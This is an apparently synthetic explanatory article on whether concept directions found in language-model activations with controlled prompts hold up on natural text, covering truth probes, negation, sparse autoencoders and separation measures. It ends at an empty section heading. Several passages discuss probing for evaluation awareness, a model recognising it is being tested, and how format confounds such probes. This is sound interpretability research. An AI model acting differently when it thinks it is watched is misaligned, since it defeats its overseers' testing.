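# Testing whether concept directions found with controlled prompts hold up in natural text

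## What a concept direction is and why the test text matters

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's internal space that separates texts that carry a concept from texts that do not. Researchers have looked for directions that correspond to truth, refusal, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, and simpler distinctions such as abstract versus concrete words. They often start from controlled prompts, which are short texts they write so that little varies except the concept. Natural text is text written for another purpose, such as an encyclopedia sentence or a message to a chatbot. A direction can separate the controlled prompts perfectly and still fail on natural text, because it may reflect some other difference between the prompts.

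### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the usual architecture, the transformer, this vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum as the residual stream, which at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. An activation is the vector the model has computed for one token at one layer.

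Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A ten-token prompt in that model produces 320 activations, one per token at each layer, and a researcher who wants one point per text has to pick one or average several. Poulis and colleagues used the last token. In such models, attention, the part of each layer that carries information between tokens, runs only from earlier tokens to later ones, so activations at the last token can carry information from the whole text. That includes the frame, the fixed wording around the target word, which causes much of the trouble with controlled prompts.

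Researchers look for directions that stand for concepts, rather than single numbers, because no single coordinate of the residual stream has to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The expectation that directions do mean something is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them are. The search for one concept direction needs only the weak form.

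*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) summarises the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a large number of features in a limited number of dimensions by placing them along almost perpendicular directions, with some interference between them. If the hypothesis is right, a change of topic or wording can shift a text slightly along a concept direction even when the concept stays the same.

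### Two ways to get a direction

The simplest way to find a concept direction is to average the activations for each category and take the difference, $\theta = \mu_A - \mu_B$. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used this difference of means to find a direction from false statements to true ones. To score a new text, the researcher projects its activation $x$ onto the line through the two averages. The score is $\theta \cdot (x - m) / \lVert\theta\rVert$, where $m$ is the midpoint between the averages, and a positive score puts the text on the side of category A.

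Suppose that activations have only two coordinates, and that two abstract texts give (5, 4) and (7, 6) while two concrete texts give (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (6, 5) and (2, 2). Their difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, and their midpoint is (4, 3.5). A new text has the activation (5, 6). Subtracting the midpoint gives (1, 2.5), whose dot product with (4, 3) is 4 + 7.5 = 11.5, and dividing by 5 gives a score of 2.3. The abstract average scores 2.5 and the concrete average −2.5, so the new text falls well on the abstract side. The four original texts score 1.1, 3.9, −2.7 and −2.3, so the sign of the score separates the abstract texts from the concrete ones perfectly.

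A linear probe gets its direction by training. Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression, in which the probability that a text belongs to category A is $\sigma(w \cdot (h - \mu))$. The activation is $h$, the average activation over all training texts is $\mu$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ to fit the labels, and the trained $w$ is the direction.

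The two methods can give different directions. Marks and Tegmark describe a case where another feature varies in the data along a direction that is not perpendicular to the concept's. Logistic regression then finds a direction tilted away from the concept's own, which reduces the interference. If the data can be split without error, training moves the result towards the divider with the widest gap. For the four points above, long training with no penalty on large weights would end near the direction (2, 1), about ten degrees from (4, 3). That difference is harmless in a toy example, but the same effect can matter a good deal in a real model.

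### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives another description of the same activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, call it an unsupervised method, which means that nobody supplies labels. It is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum,

$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, and each $f_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is active. Training keeps nearly all of the $f_i$ at zero for any one token. For Google's Gemma 3 models, which run from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists autoencoders with roughly 16,000 and 262,000 features.

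A difference of means gives one number per text, along an axis set by the researcher's labels. An autoencoder gives a short list of active features, and the researcher can then measure how much the lists for two categories overlap. Working out what each feature represents is a separate step. For example, Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists one in Gemma 3 12B that, according to its machine-written label, is active on abstract nouns for concepts, states or events, but not on concrete objects or people. Such a label is a guess based on a sample of texts, so a different sample might have led to a different label.

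### What a direction can pick up

Experiments on abstract and concrete words in Gemma 3 270M included the prompts "A nuance of the debate over immigration policy is" and "One of the components of limestone is". If every abstract text followed the first pattern and every concrete text the second, with only the target word changing, a difference of means at the last token would very likely separate the two groups. So would a ten-line program that only searches for the word "debate". The sentence frame would be a surface cue, a property of the text that predicts the category without being the concept. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) notes that the difference of means captures whatever linear signal best separates the two conditions. That signal may not be the one the researcher had in mind.

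To see how this can go wrong with the four points, suppose that the first coordinate responds only to the frame and the second only to the target word. "Limestone" in the debate frame would then have a typical activation of (6, 2), with the first number from the abstract average and the second from the concrete one. Its score is 0.7, on the abstract side. An abstract word in the components frame would lie at (2, 5) and score −0.7, on the concrete side. The direction that split the original texts without error misclassifies both, and so does the probe's direction (2, 1). Nobody could have seen this from the original four points, because either coordinate alone splits them perfectly.

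The same problem occurs in published work. In research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, the test prompts often look like benchmark questions and the other prompts look like chat. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) objects that format and context then vary together. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured the problem in a set of 400 prompts that several groups had used. A classifier given only word counts, and no activations, reached an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the probability that a random member of one category scores above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance.

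Noël also built the evaluation-awareness direction from 36 different pairs of framings, each wrapped around identical task text, in ten models. Directions built from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Directions built from different framings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Most of each direction depended on the wording, although a cosine of 0.37 is substantial in a space with so many dimensions, and about 27 percent of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings. This is a single-author preprint on one concept, with framings designed to differ, so the exact figure may not hold for other concepts.

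### Three claims

"The model has a direction for abstractness" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence:

- Separability: the activations of the two categories lie apart in these prompts.
- Transfer: the same direction, fitted on these prompts and applied without change, separates the categories in another kind of text.
- Use: the model's own computation depends on the direction, so that a change along it alters the output.

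Separability is the easiest to show. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) looks for directions that predict which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow. It treats finding an accurate one as the expected result, because a model that produces both outcomes must encode the difference somewhere. High dimensionality makes separability even easier to show. With 4,096 dimensions and twenty texts, some direction will nearly always split the texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore have to test separability on texts they didn't use to fit the direction.

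A transfer test is stricter, because the direction has to work on data of a different kind from the prompts used to compute it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a typical test, in which the researchers computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts and applied it to four other datasets, including a collection of user conversations and a set of school mathematics problems. A probe can do worse than chance on such a test. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and from layer 4 onwards these were almost perfect on held-out statements of the same form. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a feature tracking how closely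 two things are associated, such as Beijing and China, would behave this way, because close association goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. In the middle layers, the direction from the plain statements worked on both kinds, so the failure was specific to the early layers and did not apply to truth directions in general.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, distinguish global concept directions from dataset-level ones, which are meaningful only in the region of activation space that one dataset occupies. They took neurons from the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, and looked at the ten sentences in each corpus that activated each neuron most strongly. For one neuron, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia sentences began with dates, and the top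 sentences from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Both annotators found a pattern in 82 percent of the sentence sets for random directions and 80 percent of those for neurons, compared with 14 percent of sets of randomly chosen sentences. BERT is an old model, and nobody had fitted these directions to a concept, but the results show that a pattern in one corpus is weak evidence that the same pattern will appear in another.

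A probe's accuracy on new data does not show how much its direction affects the model's answers. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that probes built with logistic regression and difference of means had very similar accuracy on a new dataset. However, shifting the model's representations of false statements along the logistic regression direction produced only 13 percent of the full change in the model's answers, compared with 77 percent for the difference-of-means direction.

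### What control buys and what it costs

Controlled prompts rule out some alternative explanations for what a direction represents. Suppose a researcher looking for a direction for abstractness writes "Tell me about immigration policy" and "Tell me about limestone". A classifier can't separate these prompts by the words they share, but the topics still differ in word count and in subject, since one is political and the other geological. A direction for political topics would therefore separate this pair as well as a direction for abstractness would. The researcher has to rule out each of these explanations by choosing additional topic words.

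Each of Marks and Tegmark's curated datasets follows a fixed template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", so that true and false statements differ in little except whether the names match. Even so, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement, so a direction for probable text could have been mistaken for a direction for truth. To test for this, they added negated statements, for which the correlation was −0.63, and a dataset of nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings. Probes trained on the nonfactual text did worse than chance on some of the true/false datasets, which counts against the idea that the truth direction only represents probable text.

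The drawback of controlled prompts is that they cover a narrow range of texts. Poulis and colleagues had 1,594 plain city statements, but all of them used one template. Adding more cities would make the result for that template more precise but would not show whether it holds for other wordings. Noël found the same imbalance in a related task, ranking models by their evaluation-awareness scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability with one pair of framings was 0.018. Noël estimates that unlimited test items would raise this to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

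Natural text covers many wordings, but it also allows other explanations for the separation that controlled prompts are designed to exclude. In an encyclopedia, "limestone" tends to appear near words about quarries and "censorship" near words about governments, so a direction could separate the sentences by those neighbouring words alone. If separation drops between controlled prompts and encyclopedia sentences, the drop is hard to interpret because the frame, the sentence length, the topic and the position of the target word have all changed at once. If the researcher relaxes one control at a time, a drop suggests which control the separation depended on.

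## Designing the texts and choosing where to read the activations

To relax one control at a time, a researcher needs several sets of texts that share their target words and differ in what surrounds them. For abstract and concrete words, a useful series has five conditions:

| Condition | Example for "limestone" | Context in each text | Variation between texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category-specific frame | "One of the components of limestone is" | a short phrase | one frame per category |
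| Shared frame | "Tell me about limestone" | a short phrase | none with one frame, some with several |
| Bare word | "limestone" | none | none |
| Natural sentence | an encyclopedia sentence containing the word | a sentence | high |
| Natural passage without the word | a description of pale rock in a quarry | a paragraph | high |

Using the same sentence frame for every category removes the surface cue that category-specific frames carry, and using the word alone removes the frame too. Natural sentences bring back context, which nobody has balanced across the categories. Passages that never use the word test whether the direction responds to the concept or only to a list of words. These passages need new labels, because a concreteness rating for the word "limestone" doesn't establish how concrete a paragraph about a quarry is.

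### How much context and how much it varies

These conditions differ in both the amount of context in each text and how much that context varies between texts, so they don't form a single scale from controlled to natural. A bare word has no context and is fully controlled. A single shared frame adds context but no variation, and an encyclopedia sentence adds a good deal of both. If separation is lower for encyclopedia sentences than for bare words, either the added context or its variation could be the cause.

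Two extra conditions can distinguish the effect of context from the effect of variation. One puts every target word at the end of the same long sentence, such as "The last event of the afternoon was a talk by a visiting professor about limestone", so there is plenty of context but no variation. The other uses many very short openings, such as "Notes on" and "More about", to add variation with little context. If separation persists in the long fixed sentence but falls with the short varied openings, variation is the more likely cause.

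*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) compared three ways of presenting a word to ten models: alone, in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and in 50 sentences drawn at random from web text. Tikhomirova and Wulff predicted 58 properties of words, including concreteness, and found that words in context were easier to decode than words alone. But in the sentence condition, they averaged each word's activations over all 50 sentences. *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (2020) had earlier compared words in isolation with similar averages. Averaging cancels much of the variation between contexts. If the shifts caused by context were independent, averaging over 50 sentences would shrink them by a factor of about seven. A direction that separates these averages may still fail on single sentences, so a test on natural text should score each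 sentence separately.

### Choosing the words

The same target words should appear in every condition that has a target word, so that a change in separation can't come from new vocabulary. The abstract and concrete words should also match on any other property that a model could represent in place of abstractness, and in English they don't match by default. *LRG at SemEval-2021 Task 4* (2021), which describes an entry in a reading-comprehension contest, cites earlier findings that concrete words tend to be shorter, that many abstract nouns end in suffixes such as "-ness", and that abstract nouns tend to have more meanings. Concreteness also varies by part of speech. Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, used a standard set of human ratings in which 5 is the most concrete. Nouns averaged 3.52, verbs 2.92 and adjectives 2.49, so a list of abstract adjectives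 and concrete nouns would partly test for part of speech.

The researcher pairs each abstract word with a concrete one of similar length and frequency. "Justice" and "granite" both have seven letters, but "justice" is far more common. "Freedom" and "kitchen" also have seven letters each and are closer in frequency. The researcher also has to check how the model's tokenizer splits each word. The tokenizer of Gemma 3 270M, for example, splits "limestone" into "lim" and "estone" but keeps "justice" whole. Spelling also has to be checked, because in the experiments on that model, one of the features associated with concrete words apparently responded to the letter m, which several of those words contained.

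Texts can't be matched on every property, so it helps to test the remaining ones afterwards. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) compared human and model judgments of similarity among carefully selected abstract and concrete nouns. Their ablation experiments indicated that concreteness accounted for much of the agreement, and that other established word properties did not.

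A tighter control is to use the same word in both categories. Ghosh and Jiang asked GPT-5.1 to write one literal and one figurative sentence for each of 600 concrete nouns. For "roof", one sentence describes a storm damaging a roof, and the other describes a policy that puts a roof on salaries. Two people checked the sentences, and the final set had 500 pairs. The words in the two categories are identical in spelling, frequency and number of tokens, so only the context differs. But in the four example pairs that Ghosh and Jiang list, every figurative sentence is about companies, salaries or careers. A direction for business topics could separate those four pairs just as well as a direction for concreteness could.

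The training and test sets must not share words, and the split should be the same in every condition. Suppose a researcher has ten sentences for each noun and randomly assigns 80 percent of all sentences to training. Each noun then has about an 89 percent chance of appearing in both sets, and a probe could score well by storing a separate answer for each noun. It is safer to assign all of a noun's sentences to the same set. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applied the same principle to detecting AI-written text, keeping each human original and all the AI texts derived from it together in cross-validation so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising a topic.

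The number of texts per condition should be equal too. This matters a lot for sparse autoencoder features, because the set of features that are active at least once can only grow as texts are added. Frames and sentences are easy to equalise, since 40 words in five frames give 200 texts, and so do 40 words with five sentences each. A bare word produces the same activation every time, so repeating it adds nothing, and 40 words give only 40 distinct texts. To compare bare words with the other conditions, the researcher can draw one text per word from each of those conditions, compute the separation, and average over many draws. Using the same number of texts for each word also keeps common words from dominating. Ghosh and Jiang capped their initial pool of 50,000 Wikipedia sentences at 20 per noun for this reason.

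### Reading at the target word or at the last token

The activation at a target word depends only on that word and the text before it. In "The chain of events led to his downfall", the words that make "chain" figurative come after it, so they can't affect the activation there. Ghosh and Jiang therefore read the activation at the last token of a longer prompt, which contained the sentence followed by a question about how concrete the word was in it. However, that activation can also depend on the question, which may change how the model represents concreteness.

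Text after the target word doesn't change the activation there, so a sentence can be cut off immediately after that word. A truncated encyclopedia sentence and "Tell me about limestone" then both end at the target word, so reading at the target word is the same as reading at the last token. The frame "Limestone is" adds nothing at the target position because no wording comes before the word. Researchers who read at the target word therefore need frames that put their wording first. The form of the word also has to stay the same, since many tokenizers use different tokens for "Limestone" at the start of a text and "limestone" after a space.

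Text before the target word still affects the activations at that word. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) compared two uses of the same words, so the activations at the word could differ only because of the earlier context. In one family of small models, simple carry-over from that context explained up to 44 percent of the word-specific difference at a quarter of the model's depth. At the deepest layer, it explained only a small part of the difference in all six models.

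Reading activations at different positions in different conditions confounds the comparison. In the experiments on Gemma 3 270M, activations were read at the last token of the framed prompts, often the word "is", but at the target word in the Wikipedia sentences. If separation is lower on the Wikipedia sentences, the cause could be the natural text or the change in position. Reading the framed prompts at the target word as well would settle which it is. Passages that don't contain the target word need a separate comparison, with every condition read at the last token. Preferably, all the texts in that comparison should end with the same words.

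The token position where researchers read activations can greatly affect the results. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) looks for a direction that separates short-term from long-term choices. Its best probe was about 93 percent accurate at the line break that the chat format adds after every prompt. At the last token of the choice itself, accuracy rose to 99.2 percent, and the length of the difference-of-means vector rose from 2.62 to 30.30. By contrast, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), which looks for a direction that tracks which tasks a model prefers, found essentially the same direction at three tokens around the end of the user's message, including a final line break. Averaging over the task text did worse in Gemma-3-27B. The best position seems to depend on the concept and the model, so researchers have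 to compare positions on held-out data and then keep to one.

Averaging over tokens is also a choice that can affect the results. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token and compared scores there with the mean or maximum score over all tokens. The last token was significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. This shows that a direction fitted at one position may not work at others, but not that directions fitted on all the tokens would fail, since the paper did not test any.

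A bare word is also a problem because it may be the first token the model sees. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the marker that normally opens every text in Llama-3.1-8B. Within two layers, the activation at the first token had grown very large and pointed in almost the same direction whatever the word was. Measuring a concept direction there would therefore reveal little about the word. Llama and Mistral models normally use an opening marker, but Qwen and Pythia models do not. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that omitting the marker made predictions worse in the Gemma 3 models it studied.

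Differences in token count between words can produce a false result. If the text has no opening marker, a researcher who reads the activation at the last token of each bare word reads "justice" at the first position and "limestone" at the second. If concrete words have two tokens more often than abstract ones, the categories will separate because of token position rather than meaning. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the opening marker or, in models that lack one, by putting the same neutral token, such as a line break, before every word.

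### Choosing a layer

Many researchers report results from only one layer. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the last layer was never the best for any combination of word property and model. In models that read from left to right, less than 1 percent of the best layers were in the last fifth. Bare words also gave sharper and later peaks than words in context, so a layer that suits bare words can work less well for natural sentences.

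Even for concreteness, the two studies found different patterns across layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that word frequency peaked early and concreteness later. Ghosh and Jiang could predict concreteness ratings well from the earliest layers, and when the prompt included a sentence, the correlation fell in later layers. They used a nonlinear probe and asked about concreteness in the prompt, whereas Tikhomirova and Wulff used a linear probe at the word itself. The ratings are also for words in isolation, so a falling correlation may mean that later layers represent the word's meaning in the sentence. Neither result shows which layer is best for concreteness in general.

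Fitting a direction at every layer and plotting separation against depth for each condition gives the most information. If the comparison needs a single layer, the researcher should choose it on held-out words from the training condition and use it for every condition. Picking the best layer separately for each condition favours the conditions with the noisiest results, because the highest of many noisy values is likely to be too high.

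### Negation and truth directions

Research on truth directions shows what can happen when the training texts are too uniform. Poulis and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models, two from the Llama family and two from Gemma 2, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. They trained a separate probe at every layer for each of nine tasks, using 70 percent of the statements for training and 30 percent for testing:

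| Task | What the model has to check | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | one fact: "The city of Paris is in France." | 1,594 |
| F1 | one negated fact: "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | 1,594 |
| F2 | two facts joined by "and" | 1,594 |
| F3 | how many of two cities are in a country | 2,000 |
| F4 | how many of five cities are in a country | 2,000 |
| F5 | how many of six cities are in each of two countries | 2,000 |
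| A1 | one arithmetic operation: "37 + 15 = 52." | 1,000 |
| A2 | two operations | 1,000 |
| A3 | three operations | 1,000 |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for F0 to F3 were almost perfect from the early or middle layers, while those for arithmetic and longer counting tasks peaked much later. Probes that worked well on one task often worked poorly on a harder one. At layer 25, a probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on F4 itself. Poulis and colleagues attribute such failures to the number of steps needed to check a statement. They acknowledge that the harder statements are also longer, so length could account for part of the drop.

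The probes that ranked negated statements backwards in layers 4 to 10 came from F0, where no statement contains "not". Poulis and colleagues explain the reversal with two directions that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in 2024. One of them, $t_G$, separates true from false whether or not a statement is negated. The other, $t_P$, separates them correctly in affirmative statements and the wrong way round in negated ones. In a simplified version, the activation relative to the average is

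$$h = \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

If every training statement is affirmative, $p$ is always +1 and the difference of means is $2(t_G + t_P)$, so the training data can't separate the two parts. Suppose they are perpendicular, with $t_G$ of length 1 and $t_P$ of length 2. A true affirmative statement scores $(1 + 4)/\sqrt{5} = 2.24$ on this direction, and a false one scores −2.24. A true negated statement scores $(1 - 4)/\sqrt{5} = -1.34$ and a false one scores 1.34, so every false negated statement scores above every true one and the AUROC on negated statements is 0. If $t_G$ has length 2 and $t_P$ has length 1, a true negated statement scores 1.34 and the same training method ranks negated statements correctly.

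The measurements fit this account. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and $t_G$ about 0.1. At layer 12 they explained about 0.33 each, and by layer 16 $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so the equal balance they found seems to reflect a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of truth directions.

Researchers had disagreed about why truth probes fail on negation. According to Poulis and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) showed that published classifiers did not work on negated statements. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) adds that the failure persisted even when the training data included negated statements, and that truth probes have also tracked sentence length and word frequency. By contrast, Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their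 opposites improved results on other negated statements. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the $t_P$ terms in the formula cancel and the difference of means is $2t_G$, which suggests why this training can help. It might not be enough, though, because mixing the data can't produce a strong $t_G$ in a layer that barely has one.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that the model matters more than the type of probe. The researchers trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. They used one layer per model, which was layer 12 or 13 in the smaller models and layer 33 in the largest. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, a lenient threshold because 0.5 is chance level. Poulis and colleagues found failure at some depths of one model and success at others, so when models are compared at single layers, a low score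 could reflect either a weaker model or a badly chosen layer. More recently, Laubrock found that probes could decode the truth of negated statements at or near ceiling in every model tested, although several base models did not use this information in their answers.

Poulis and colleagues also added an instruction, putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For F0 to F2, the resulting directions were almost perpendicular to those from the plain statements. Four differently worded instructions gave directions close to one another. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic had a mean AUROC on F0 to F2 of 1.0 with the instruction and 0.96 without it.

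Their controls show that the request to judge correctness explains only part of the change in direction. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference. Removing "Answer" brought the direction back close to that of the plain statement, even with the question still there. A meaningless opening ("Green table running bright.") with "Answer:" kept at the end also moved the direction away from that of the plain statement, though less than the real instruction did. Part of the shift therefore seems to come from reading the activation after extra words, at a different place relative to the statement.

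Success on the training prompts is not evidence that a direction will hold up when a text varies something those prompts held constant. In F0, none of the training prompts contained "not". A study of abstractness might hold constant the frame, the position of the word or the part of speech. Ghosh and Jiang restricted their main analysis to nouns, and when they repeated their test of literal and figurative uses with verbs, the separation was smaller.

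If every word in both lists has seven letters and one token, length can't explain the separation between the categories, but the direction remains untested on longer words. It's better to let such properties vary and give both categories the same mix, such as ten one-token words and ten two-token words each. It's also better to vary the frames and use the same ones for both categories. With five shared frames, a researcher can fit the direction on four and test it on the fifth with new words, then repeat this with each frame left out in turn.

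## Measuring how far apart two categories are

After choosing the texts, the layer and the token position, the researcher has one activation per text and projects it onto the concept direction to get a score. The next step is to measure how far apart the two categories' scores are. Researchers use several measures, which can give very different results on the same data.

### Difference of means and d-prime

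The simplest measure is the difference between the two average scores, $m_A - m_B$. In the toy example with four texts, the averages were 2.5 and −2.5, so the difference is 5. This difference depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by ten would increase it to 50 without making any text easier to classify. Because activations differ in size between layers and models, raw differences aren't comparable across them. The difference also doesn't measure how much the texts within a category vary.

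D-prime corrects for both problems by dividing by the typical spread:

$$d' = \frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_A^2 + s_B^2)}}$$

Here $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ are the variances of the scores within each category. The abstract texts in the toy example scored 1.1 and 3.9, with a variance of 1.96, and the concrete ones scored −2.7 and −2.3, with a variance of 0.04. The average variance is 1, so d-prime is 5. (Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when computing the variances would give 3.5. The choice matters this much only because each category has two texts.)

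Spread matters a great deal for single texts. Suppose the scores of concrete texts follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and those of abstract texts follow one with mean 3. The table compares a standard deviation of 1 in both categories with a standard deviation of 3:

| Measure | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 3 | 3 |
| D-prime | 3 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.76 |
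| Accuracy with the threshold at 1.5 | 93% | 69% |
| Between-category variance divided by within-category variance | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Area shared by the two curves | 0.13 | 0.62 |

The difference of means is the same in both columns, but the threshold misclassifies about one text in 15 in the first column and nearly one in three in the second. Varied contexts could similarly spread out individual texts along a concept direction without changing the averages.

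Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used d-prime to study why steering works for some behaviours and not others in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They had 36 datasets, each about one behaviour of Llama 2 7B Chat, and rescaled the scores in each so that the category means fell at +1 and −1. The datasets then differ only in spread, and d-prime is 2 divided by the common standard deviation. The scores clustered tightly around the two means when steering worked well, and the categories overlapped when it worked poorly. The d-prime values probably overestimate the separation in new texts, because the scores came from the same activations that had produced the direction.

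Because d-prime depends only on means and variances, it can mislead when the scores are far from normally distributed. Suppose ten concrete texts all score 0, nine abstract texts score 1, and a tenth abstract text scores 101. A threshold at 0.5 classifies all 20 correctly, but the outlier inflates the variance so much that d-prime is only 0.52.

The formula should also keep the sign of the difference. Braun and colleagues take the absolute value, which is harmless when the direction comes from the same data. In a transfer test, it would hide a reversal, and the truth probes that ranked negated statements backwards would look successful.

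### AUROC and accuracy

AUROC comes from comparing every text in one category with every text in the other:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs where A scores higher} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{n_A\, n_B}$$

The name AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from an equivalent way to compute it. The researcher varies the threshold, plots the true positive rate (the share of category A above the threshold) against the false positive rate (the share of category B above it), and measures the area under the curve. If both categories have normally distributed scores with equal variance, AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, so a d-prime of 3 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98 and a d-prime of 1 to 0.76.

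AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the outlier at 101 doesn't lower it, and AUROC in that example is 1. But once the order is perfect, moving the categories further apart doesn't raise AUROC. D-primes of 4 and 6 both correspond to an AUROC that rounds to 1.00. Controlled prompts often reach this ceiling, so a researcher who relaxes one control and sees AUROC stay at 1.00 may miss a real loss of separation.

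AUROC also averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. A practical detector might be allowed to raise a false alarm on only 1 percent of the texts without the concept. With normally distributed scores, it would then catch about 75 percent of the texts with the concept at a d-prime of 3, but only 9 percent at a d-prime of 1, even though the AUROC at a d-prime of 1 is 0.76.

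Accuracy is the share of texts on the correct side of a particular threshold. It is the easiest measure to explain and the closest to actual use, but it depends on the mix of categories and the choice of threshold as well as on separation. If 95 percent of the texts are concrete, calling every text concrete is 95 percent accurate. Computing accuracy separately for each category and averaging the results avoids this problem. With a fixed threshold, adding the same amount to every score can greatly reduce accuracy, even though AUROC and d-prime stay the same.

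*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's thesis on the same experiments, adds two measures that don't assume the distributions have a particular shape. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the overlap coefficient is the area shared by the two density curves. In the thesis, d-prime correlated significantly with both AUROC and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic across datasets. Reporting all of these measures adds little when the scores are roughly bell-shaped.

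### The variance ratio and the choice of direction

Another measure divides the variance between categories by the variance within them. With two categories of equal size, the variance between them is $(m_A - m_B)^2/4$, so the ratio is $d'^2/4$ and gives the same information as d-prime, without the sign. The ratio is useful mainly because it also works for three or more categories, where there is no single difference of means.

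The ratio also leads to a different choice of direction. Linear discriminant analysis finds the direction that maximises it,

$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within categories. This direction can separate categories that overlap along the difference of means. Suppose the first coordinate of the activation has a standard deviation of 1 and category means 1 apart, while the second has the same standard deviation and no difference between categories. The difference of means then lies along the first coordinate, and d-prime is 1. But if the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.94 within each category, subtracting 0.94 times the second from the first cancels most of the variation and leaves the gap intact. D-prime along the new direction is about 2.9.

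Two categories with a low d-prime along the difference of means may therefore still be well separated along another direction. A researcher comparing conditions has to fit the direction the same way in each one, because a change of method can look like a change in separation. Linear discriminant analysis also needs many texts. With 4,096 coordinates and only a few hundred texts, $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse, so the researcher has to add a correction or reduce the number of dimensions.

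### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is a good way to compare two concept directions because it doesn't depend on how long the vectors are. Braun and colleagues trained steering vectors on the same samples with seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. The cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but the vectors steered about equally well, so a low cosine similarity between two directions doesn't establish that one of them is useless.

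Cosine similarity between the average activations of two categories is a poor measure of how far apart the categories are, because activations often have a large component common to all texts. Suppose the averages are (100, 3) and (100, 0), and the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each category. The cosine similarity is above 0.999, but d-prime along the second coordinate is 3.

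Cosine values are also hard to compare across models. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a LessWrong post, compared the SAE features of pairs of texts. Pairs on the same topic but in different forms had a higher cosine similarity than pairs on different topics, by over 0.36 in GPT-2 Small and about 0.13 in Gemma 2 9B. The post attributes the smaller gap to Gemma's denser activations, which raise the similarity of every pair. It reports that other measures of clustering by topic were higher in Gemma.

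### Jaccard overlap of active features

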